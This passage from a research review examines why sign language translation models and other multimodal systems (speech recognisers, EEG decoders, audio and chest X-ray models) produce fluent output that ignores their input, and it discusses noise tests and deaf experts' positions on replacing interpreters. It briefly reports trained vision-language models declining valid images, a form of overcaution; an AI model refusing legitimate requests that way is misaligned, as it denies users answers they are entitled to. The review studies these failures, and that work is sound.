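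The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters issued a joint statement on signing avatars in 2018. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite it for the position that projects should support access when no interpreter is available and should not displace interpreters. A fair test would therefore require a system to match an interpreter where one is available, and otherwise compare it with typing or handwritten notes. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* (2025) adds a right to choose qualified interpreters. It is about International Sign, which signers use at international events, but if the same right covers software, deaf people would need error rates for their own kind of signing, explained in their own sign language, to make that choice.

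Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues would accept AI for transport announcements and recorded information if deaf experts verify the quality, but never as an adequate replacement for interpreters in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings. This is the safer rule wherever an institution could book an interpreter. It is harder to apply in emergencies, where some of Atwell and colleagues' respondents said the technology could help. An imperfect translation may then be better than none, provided that the hearing person repeats back the important facts and the deaf person can confirm them.

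Most of these proposals also include a way for users to complain. Complaints would reveal errors that a reader can see, like "grey" for "prey". They would undercount lost negations and missing conditions, because the people affected often don't know anything went wrong. To find those errors, developers need bilingual deaf judges to compare the text with the video, including in conversations that seemed to go well.

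## Are the causes special to signing or common to multimodal models?

Bilingual judges can find errors, but the remedy depends on the cause. The evidence on signing suggests three possible causes, each of which would produce a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The model trains on too few examples of signing with text | All kinds of error shrink at a similar rate as data grows |
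| Lost signal | The tracker, the frame sampling or the encoder drops information before the decoder can use it | Errors cluster on fast, small or spatial cues, however large the model or dataset |
| Rewarded guessing | Using the video lowers the training loss very little | The output changes little when someone removes or swaps the video |

General models help separate these explanations because they train on far more data than sign language models. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that open video models train on 9 million to 172 million samples, while YouTube-SL-25 has 2.2 million captions. If general models fail in the same ways on tasks unrelated to signing, a shortage of signing data can't be the whole explanation.

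### How much does a model lose by guessing?

During training, a translation model predicts each caption piece by piece, and each prediction has a penalty called the loss. The loss for a word is its surprisal, the measure that Karabüklü and colleagues used to compare sentences. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of three bits.

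A model that ignores the video pays for all the uncertainty that the preceding words leave. That uncertainty splits in two:

uncertainty given the preceding words = what the video can remove + what remains even with the video

Some uncertainty always remains because the same signing has several correct translations. In an invented forecast, the caption so far reads "Tomorrow it will rain in the". The four compass directions are equally likely, and for each one the writer is equally likely to use the noun ("north") or the adjective ("northern half"). In another invented example, the signer fingerspells a name and the caption reads "My teacher's name is Oksana".

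| | "north" | "Oksana" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the video | 1/8 | 1/4,096 |
| Loss without the video | 3 bits | 12 bits |
| Probability after reading the signing correctly | 1/2 | 1 |
| Loss after reading the signing correctly | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Saved by reading | 2 bits | 12 bits |

Reading the name lowers the loss six times as much as reading the direction. But training lowers the average loss over all captions, so frequency matters too. If every caption names a direction and one in 100 contains a name like Oksana, reading the signs for directions lowers the average loss by 2 bits per caption, about 17 times the 0.12 bits from reading fingerspelled names.

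Reading grammatical cues correctly may lower a model's loss very little. If one caption in 20 is a question and only the signer's eyebrows show which ones are, reading the eyebrows perfectly lowers the loss by at most 0.29 bits per caption on average.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove the general result for questions about images. A model that ignores the image has a loss higher than the best possible by exactly the information the image adds once the question is known. They also argue, as *SignRAG* does, that a decoder that already writes well makes the problem worse, because its errors are small and do little to improve the visual part.

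This explains what a model learns first better than what it never learns. Ahmed and colleagues write that more data of the same kind can't separate a model that reads the image from one that guesses from the text. That is too strong, because the model that reads the image has the lower loss whenever the image adds any information. Once a decoder has learned all it can from the text, it can improve only by using the video. With enough training it should learn to do so, unless the reduction in loss is very small or the visual cue never reaches the decoder.

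### Answering without the image

General models score well on many benchmarks without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from three medical and three general benchmarks without the images or videos, and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The team also trained a small text-only language model on the published questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

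Figures like these include lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% on a four-option test would keep half its accuracy by choosing at random. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports chance levels as well. On VideoMME, a four-option test of video understanding, GPT-5 got 48.2% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.2%. If the models guessed at random whenever they couldn't answer from the text, GPT-5 could answer about 31% of the questions that way and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%. The paper's claim that text alone is enough for 40% to 60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks is therefore somewhat high, but the share is still large.

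These results are better evidence about the tests than about the models, because a model that can answer without the image may still use it when it has one. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written to depend on the image, and six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without it. *SurgCheck* (2026) found that one model trained on surgical images could often answer questions about an instrument's action or target from the text, but still needed the image for questions about spatial relations. The loss argument predicts this difference, since a model gains little from the image when the question already suggests the answer.

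Guessing is harder in sign language translation because the model has to write a whole sentence instead of choosing an option. The systems that Ranum and colleagues tested scored almost zero when given noise as input, though they still produced most of the right function words.

Training data can also encourage guessing. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues started from 263,071 training questions and kept the 69.1% that GPT-5-mini could not answer from the text alone. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on each set. With 64 frames per video, the model averaged 57.2% on three benchmarks before this training, 53.3% after training on all the questions, and 59.5% after training on the filtered ones. The reported 6.2-point gain is the difference between the two trained models. Compared with the starting model, training on the filtered questions raised the average by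 only 2.3 points. More strikingly, training on the full set lowered it by 3.9 points.

Ahmed and colleagues instead added training examples in which the right response is to decline. They showed each question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. Before training, models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images as if they had the evidence. After training, they did so for 3% to 18%. However, the trained models sometimes refused valid images too, in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs of one model. The remaining errors were mostly on wrong images of the same kind, which supports the earlier point about *SignDPO* that swapped clips of real signing are better for training than blank input.

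### Present in the encoder, missing from the answer

A model can also fail on a movement that its encoder has recorded. To check for this, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the encoder's output. If the probe can sort clips by direction of movement, the output contains that information.

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic videos of one shape moving left, right, up or down. Kim and colleagues did it with speed. They compared a model built on V-JEPA, an encoder that learned by predicting hidden parts of videos, with one built on SigLIP, which learned to match single images with text. Each team then trained its models on questions that require the cue. For speed, the table gives accuracy after 8,000 training steps.

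| Cue | Encoder | Probe | Answer after ordinary training | Answer after training that requires the cue | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | LLaVA-Video's encoder | 99.8% | 27.6% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Speed | V-JEPA | 86.7% | 33.5% | 91.5% | 33.3% |
| Speed | SigLIP | 36.4% | 35.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |

The first two rows fit the loss argument. The models had the information but answered at chance until training required them to use it. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in a widely used video training set depend on direction, so a model can ignore it with almost no penalty. The SigLIP row shows a lost signal, because the same extra questions made no difference at that point. By the end of training, the SigLIP model reached 55.7%, compared with 98.7% for V-JEPA, so a model can partly rebuild a weak signal.

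The 99.7% accuracy for direction holds only for simple shapes on plain backgrounds. With photographed objects on real backgrounds, accuracy was 61.0%, or 72.5% when the model was also trained to predict the motion.

Kim and colleagues generated their questions automatically from public videos. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows someone closing it when played backwards, so the program that reversed the clip can label it correctly. Such examples made up about 6% of a training mix of only 4.53 million samples. Their four-billion-parameter model still averaged 72.1 across twelve benchmark scores, compared with 61.1 for the best open model of its size. The lead shrinks to about four points without the three scores where it was largest. Even so, the result is good evidence that the kind of data can matter more than the amount, although the 4.53 million samples don't include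 the large quantity of uncaptioned video that V-JEPA had already learned from.

Some signals never reach the language model. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether the camera was panning, tilting or zooming. The models scored between 13.7% and 24.3% with six options, where chance is 16.7%, while people scored 98% on a sample of 50 clips. A probe on the encoder of one open model reached only 39.3% with four options, where chance is 25%, and no later stage did better.

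In the same study, detection of spatial oddities, such as inserted objects, rose from 19.3% to 56.2% between the seven-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of one model, while detection of temporal oddities, such as shuffled frames, stayed at about 3%. The lost-signal explanation predicts this uneven pattern, but here it comes from larger models rather than more data.

### Where better training or input closed the gap

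Most of those models are a year or more behind the leaders, and some newer ones do use motion. In *Watch, Don't Glance*, a November 2026 benchmark of generated videos, three recent open models lost about 14 points when given only the last frame. Two of the stronger models lost about 10 points when the frames were shuffled. The smallest of the three lost only 1.5 points from shuffling, so it evidently made little use of frame order.

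Higher frame rates help once a model has learned to use them. According to *MotionAtlas* (2026), general models improved on detailed motion when the number of frames rose from 8 to 16, then got worse at 32. One model kept improving up to 32 after training on descriptions that require closely spaced frames. General models also gained little from extra frames of signing, and a lack of such training could be part of the reason.

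Tracked points can carry a lot of information too. In *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026), a model that saw one example of each of 20 actions recognised 69.2% of new clips from body points alone, 66.8% from video alone, and 77.4% from both. Each input evidently contains information that the other lacks, which is a reason to be cautious about systems such as SL2T that use only landmarks. Whole-body actions are also much coarser than the difference between two handshapes.

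### What do the newest models still miss?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The main score is the probability that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the flagship Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

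A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A second language model attributed 72% to visual perception.

Images accompany 58% of the questions, so visual errors would be common even if images were no harder than text. Still, the 73% figure implies that models got questions with images wrong at least about twice as often as questions without them. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so the 73% describes hard cases, not everyday use. All the images are stills, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about how models handle movement.

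Extra reasoning helped little with images. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. GPT-5 gained nothing from more reasoning about signs. These results could mean that the encoder dropped information, which reasoning can't restore, or that the models failed to use information they had, which the probes show can happen.

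The gap is closing quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Kelly and colleagues don't say what produced the gain, which may have come from changes to the data, the encoder or the training.

If every model lost the same signal, they should all fail on the same items. The evidence on this conflicts. *HumanVQA* (2026) identified 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. Kelly and colleagues found more overlap in which questions models failed, including one spatial question that 15 of the 18 models failed while doing much better on its three variants. However, they used questions that models had already failed, which makes shared weaknesses easier to find.

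A leading model can still misread small facial cues. *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a face turned to the camera with the eyes looking to the left. GPT-6 Astra answered three times that the person was looking at the observer. One published example doesn't show how often this happens, but signers use gaze to mark whose words they are quoting, so the same mistake could attribute a quote to the wrong person.

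### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Failure on signing | Best fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Uni-Sign can't use the eyebrows | Lost signal | Its input leaves out the eyebrow points |
| General models miss fast fingerspelling | Lost signal, then lack of suitable training | One frame a second skips letters, but extra frames help little |
| SHuBERT's decoder prefers statements to questions | Rewarded guessing | Its input includes the eyebrows, and it prefers the statement even with the face and hands covered |
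| A BSL recogniser skips pointing | Training that didn't require the cue | A small added detector raised recovery from 6% to 62% |
| Rare signs and small sign languages | Too little data | Scores rose with more video, including video of other sign languages |
| Classifier constructions | Unclear | Examples seldom repeat, the path needs dense frames, and captions often name the object anyway |

The prediction that performance would improve evenly was wrong, since SL2T still loses claws and tenses after training on 100,000 hours. More data clearly helped, and it is the right way to fix vocabulary errors. The other two causes are common to multimodal models, but they do more harm in signing because so much of its grammar is fast, small or spatial.

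A probe like the one Lee and colleagues used would help developers decide how to address failures on classifier signs. If a simple model could distinguish an uphill path from a downhill one using the encoder's output, developers should change the training. If it couldn't, they should change the input or the encoder first.

The remedy may also be harder to apply to signing than to ordinary video. Reversing a clip of a rice cooker gives a new clip with a known meaning, but reversing a signed sentence usually gives nonsense, and mirroring it gives roughly what a left-handed signer would produce, with the same meaning. Signers would therefore have to film the pairs, like the eyebrow pairs proposed earlier as a test. An avatar like those in *SignNet-1M* might make this cheaper if software could change only the eyebrows and deaf signers confirmed that the result was a natural question.

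## Do the same hidden errors occur in other low-resource modalities?

If guessing comes from the way developers train multimodal models, it should also occur with other inputs. The best places to look are low-resource modalities, meaning kinds of input for which little data paired with text exists. In signing, four conditions help to hide the guesses:

1. The output is in a language the model already knows very well, so a wrong translation reads as smoothly as a right one.
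2. The paired data is small or repetitive, so a model can do well by choosing among familiar sentences.
3. The usual scores compare one text with another and ignore the input.
4. Few of the people who build, test or read the output can understand the source.

Brain recordings meet all four conditions. Speech, other audio and medical images meet only some, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each condition matters.

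### Brain recordings and random numbers

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers hope to turn these signals into text for people who cannot speak because of paralysis. Much of the work uses ZuCo, a dataset of EEG and eye movements recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. A pretrained language model generates each sentence from the signals recorded as the person read each word.

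Early EEG-to-text results looked promising, but nobody had compared the mainstream systems with a version that received no brain signal. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on either EEG or random numbers and tested each model on both. The table shows results for one language model, BART. BLEU-1 counts only matching single words.

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing |
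|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Random numbers | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Random numbers | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The brain signal made no useful difference. The last column shows why the earlier scores looked good. With teacher forcing, the model chooses each word after being given the correct preceding words. This is normal in training, but in a test it reveals much of the answer, and a real user's device would not have those words.

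Without that help, the output was unrelated to what the person was reading. For a lukewarm film review, the model trained and tested on EEG produced a sentence about a man elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. The model trained on random numbers produced one about a man who studied at the University of Virginia. Many outputs began "He was", presumably because the Wikipedia sentences include many biographies.

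The sign language systems that Ranum and colleagues tested were much better than the EEG systems, since they lost nearly all of their score when given noise. Without teacher forcing, the EEG systems never scored above 1.3 BLEU-4, even on real recordings. But Jo and colleagues' test is stricter in one respect, because they also trained models on noise. Training a sign language model the same way would show how high it could score from the captions alone.

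In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models and again found no significant difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They blame the dataset, because a person's EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo doesn't include the same person reading the same sentence in several sessions.

They therefore recorded a new dataset, COFETT, over eight days per participant. People read a sentence word by word, then silently recalled it, and each sentence came up either four or 16 times. The models now produced a list of numbers meant to represent the sentence's meaning, instead of text. The score was the correlation between this list and the one for the correct sentence. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, the eight models scored 9.1 to 17.1 with EEG and 1.4 to 6.5 with noise.

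Zhang, Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that EEG contains language a model can decode, but the noise scores printed for COFETT are identical to those for ZuCo, to two decimal places, for all eight models. Two datasets with different sentences are unlikely to produce identical scores, so the team may have copied the figures instead of rerunning the noise test. The training and test recordings also come from different sessions with the same person and repeat the same sentences, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence from its training data. When the team replaced the repeated sentences with new ones, the benchmark became worse at distinguishing between models, which fits that explanation.

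Systems that use electrodes implanted on the brain produce accurate text, so decoding language from the brain is possible. It is still unclear whether electrodes on the scalp pick up enough signal to do the same.

### Speech recognisers that write during silence

English speech is a useful contrast because it isn't a low-resource modality. OpenAI's Whisper had far more training data than any sign language system, but it still produces sentences that nobody said. Anyone who knows English can check a transcript by listening to the recording.

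In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper twice in 2023, at most about a month apart. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said. Reviewers then confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a step about softened butter in a mixing bowl the first time and one about egg wash the second.

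The team judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a relationship. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2% for other speakers. The clips from speakers with aphasia also had more time without speech (41% against 15%), which probably gave Whisper more opportunity to invent text. By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text.

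Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognition, hides this. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi et al., 2026) compared six commercial services on similar interviews, using transcripts from October 2023. Whisper had the third-lowest error rate for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia in the data, but it was also the only service found to invent sentences, which it did in at least 0.9% of clips. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. Word error rate can't distinguish invented sentences from a faithfully transcribed stutter, since both add words. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor's visits.

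The failure is much easier to measure in audio without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These rates are for the model without the safeguards that Whisper's own software can apply, and they also depend on the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model wrote text for 40.3% of clips without speech.

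Zolkepli attributes these errors to the language prior, as in sign language translation. The invented text comes from a fairly small stock of phrases, such as "thank you for watching", much as a failing sign language model kept repeating the opening of a weather forecast. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) turned the most common phrases into a list for filtering transcripts.

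These failures can seem rare or common depending on the test data. Zolkepli searched several audio collections and found them in 0.41% of clips from a set of podcasts and online videos, which had been cut so that the clips contain speech, but in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut online audio. Sign language datasets are also selective, consisting mostly of clips matched to captions, so testing on them shows little about what a model writes when a person scratches their nose or waits for a reply.

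Training on clips without speech reduces invented text but can make a model miss real speech. One version of Whisper, fine-tuned for Malay with such clips, wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that somebody really spoke, compared with 69.8% for standard large-v3. Zolkepli therefore also trained on synthetic clips in which a voice says "thank you for watching" and other phrases that are often invented. In 33 pairs of models that differed only in these clips, adding them reduced invention in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free clips in a harder set of real recordings that had made a model fail. A sign language model would likewise need examples of people who aren't signing and of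 people who really sign the phrases it tends to invent.

Speech recognisers other than OpenAI's Whisper also invent text. Koenecke and colleagues believed the problem was specific to OpenAI because five rival companies' services invented nothing on the 187 clips, but these were clips on which Whisper had failed, so they were a weak test of the others. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), newer recognisers such as Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for about a quarter of clips that contained only noise. *HALAS* (2026), in which people marked inventions by hand, reports invention rates of 21.4% to 43.8% for the models it covers, and finds inventions even in transcripts with a word error rate of about 6%. Its clips may be unusually difficult, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for everyday speech.

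A one-word error can flip the meaning of a sentence. *Back to Basics* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser that turned "no I can" into "no I can't", which is the reverse of the walnut error.

### When the output language is unfamiliar

In languages with little data, Whisper's errors are often far worse but easier to notice. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) includes an example from Bambara, a West African language. One version of Whisper transcribed a clip as a long row of sixes, which even someone who doesn't know Bambara can see is wrong. Two other versions transcribed the same clip in Arabic script, although the reference is in Latin letters.

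*WAXAL* (2026), a collection of about 2,340 hours of transcribed speech in 19 African languages, shows what happens as models improve. Before any further training, Whisper large-v3 used the wrong script for 50.8% of the Amharic clips. It wrote the wrong language or gibberish for 76.8% of those in Malagasy. Fine-tuning on the collection cut Whisper's average word error rate across the 19 languages from 122.5% to 51.2%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

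On Malagasy, however, fine-tuning mostly replaced gibberish with repetition, such as "ny ny ny", in about 87% of clips. Two other models fine-tuned on the same collection had word error rates of 33% and 23% on Malagasy, so a lack of data alone does not explain Whisper's failure.

Some of the errors that remain in better models are harder to spot. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 3n transcribed one clip in Akan, a Ghanaian language, with a word error rate of only 7%, but it changed a plural subject to a singular one. In another clip, women who were standing became women at a shop or counter. *WAXAL* used a language model to judge how much of the meaning each transcript kept, and the fine-tuned Gemma averaged 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers of Akan and Amharic rated 99 of the transcripts, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the judge's (a correlation of 0.71).

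This supports the first condition. A model's mistakes are obvious when it writes the output language poorly, but they start to look like ordinary sentences as it becomes more fluent. Sign language systems that write English start with a decoder that is already fluent, so they mostly skip the stage when mistakes are obvious.

### Answering questions about missing audio

Audio-language models answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on three benchmarks, with and without the audio. Others have run the same kind of test on general models with images. One question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which can be answered from the text alone. The table gives average accuracy. Its last column, calculated for this report, compares only the points each model scored above chance.

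| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Chance | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

As in the image tests, the figure of 60% to 72% includes lucky guesses. The figures in the last column exclude these guesses but are still high for a test of listening. Speech questions depended most on the audio.

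Foo and colleagues also report that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that need audio require the whole clip. This estimate is much too low because they cut each clip into as many as five pieces and counted a question as answerable from a fragment if any piece led to the right answer. With five pieces and four answer options, random guessing would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time.

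Some benchmark designers have since run the test themselves, though they don't always interpret it the same way. *MedMosaic* (2026), a medical audio benchmark, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without the audio and concludes that the audio matters. It does, but the model kept 63% of its accuracy, within the range that worried Foo and colleagues. *GlobeAudio* (2026) also reports a sharp fall for a leading open model.

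Models do worse when the right response is to admit that the recording doesn't contain the answer. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) gave two systems recordings of people reading aloud and asked 235 questions that the recordings didn't answer. One system, Qwen2-Audio, takes the audio directly. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and has a language model answer from the transcript, a design similar to translating through glosses. Even when allowed to say they didn't know, the systems invented answers to 69.8% and 67.7% of the questions.

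The transcript-based system had looked much safer when the team used a synthetic voice. On one set of questions, it invented answers to 11.1% with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human readers. The synthetic speech was easier to transcribe, while human recordings led to errors such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". Sign language researchers could be misled in the same way if they use avatars to produce cheap test clips.

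Asking the same question repeatedly would not expose most of these inventions. Qwen2-Audio's ten answers were all right or all wrong for 92% of the unanswerable questions, so disagreement between them predicted its errors no better than chance. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text by comparing two runs, and they acknowledge that this misses any that came out the same both times. Nesterenko and colleagues did better with a simple classifier that used the model's internal state before it wrote anything. Its AUC was 0.77, with a wide margin of error because the model declined so few questions. Like the reliability measure for signing, the classifier requires access to the model's internals.

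Audio-language models can neglect the voice much as sign language translation models neglect the face. The six models in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) judged a speaker's emotion mainly from the words, and did much worse when only the voice conveyed it. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) suggests that newer models have not solved the broader problem. The two best models it covers, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, each hallucinated in more than 30% of their responses.

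### Medical reports written from habit

Medical images have relatively many expert readers, and their reports are repetitive. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present. They then asked the same questions about X-rays from other patients, for whom the correct answers were the opposite.

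A model that relied fully on the image would have changed every correct answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, changed none because it answered "yes" to everything. Another model changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it flipped. The three multimodal models that used the image changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. A language model given only the question scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions in which the finding was always present.

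Models that write whole reports tend instead to describe a healthy patient. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) found that five report generators all wrote reports with no abnormal findings when given a blank image. The developers consider this reasonable because a blank image contains no evidence of disease, though they would prefer the model to ask for a valid one. They are right to prefer that, because a normal report after a failed upload looks the same as one for a healthy patient. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) similarly found that an older generator still planned a ten-part report for a black image, compared with an average of 12.8 parts for real images.

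Models also repeat templates when they write reports on real scans. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) covers three-dimensional chest scans with an average of 3.43 abnormal findings each. Two models that worked directly from the images mentioned only 1.51 and 1.97 on average, and some published systems kept producing the same long template describing a normal scan. A report that leaves out a tumour can still match most of the reference text.

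A general model may err in the opposite direction. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they never supplied, 200 times for each of five image types. It invented diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, much more often than normal results. The invented answer evidently depends on which answers the model's training and the question make likely, so a safe default in one setting is weak evidence of a safe default in another.

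Some invented details come directly from the training reports. Radiologists often write that something is "unchanged" because they have the patient's previous scan, but the model gets the sentence without that scan. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), models trained this way invent comparisons even for patients with no previous scan. Sign language captions train models to make the same kind of error when they name something, such as a joystick, that the signer introduced in an earlier clip.

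### Where the comparison breaks down

The table sets these cases beside signing. "Text-only scores" means that the usual scores ignore the input.

| Modality | Conditions met | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing (PHOENIX) | All four | Replace the video with noise | BLEU-4 falls from 21–24 to at most 1.2 |
| EEG | All four | Train and test on noise | Same scores as with real EEG |
| English speech | Fluent output, text-only scores | Remove the speech | Whisper large-v3 writes words for 62% of silent clips and 97% of music clips |
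| Speech in languages with little data | Little data, text-only scores, often few readers | Compare transcripts with what people said | Obvious gibberish at first, subtler errors after fine-tuning |
| Audio questions | Fluent output, text-only scores | Remove the audio | Models keep 60–72% of their accuracy |
| Chest X-rays | Fluent output, repetitive reports, text-only scores | Swap in an X-ray with the opposite answer | Three models keep about half of their correct answers, and one keeps all |

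Fluent output and text-only scores occur in nearly every row, so they probably do the most to hide errors. Whisper shows that a model trained on a large dataset can still invent text if the dataset has few examples where the correct output is empty.

The modalities differ most in who can check the output. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%, so hospitals have people who can catch the errors. There are also many fluent signers whom developers could hire to check translations. Nobody can read a sentence from an EEG trace, so the noise test is essential there.

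The input may also not contain the answer. A single X-ray can't show whether a shadow has grown since last year, and scalp recordings may not contain enough information to recover whole sentences. More training can't supply the missing information, and the right output may be a refusal. A well-filmed signed conversation does contain what the signer said, although a short clip from it may not. When a system fails on the whole conversation, the cause is either the system itself or its developers' choice of which input to keep.

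Unlike an X-ray, signing is also a language, with its own grammar and a signer who means something by it and can object to a bad translation. A speech recogniser writes down words in the order they are spoken, so a transcript has more or less one correct form and counting wrong words makes sense. Errors in sign language translation are harder to count because a signed sentence has many good translations.
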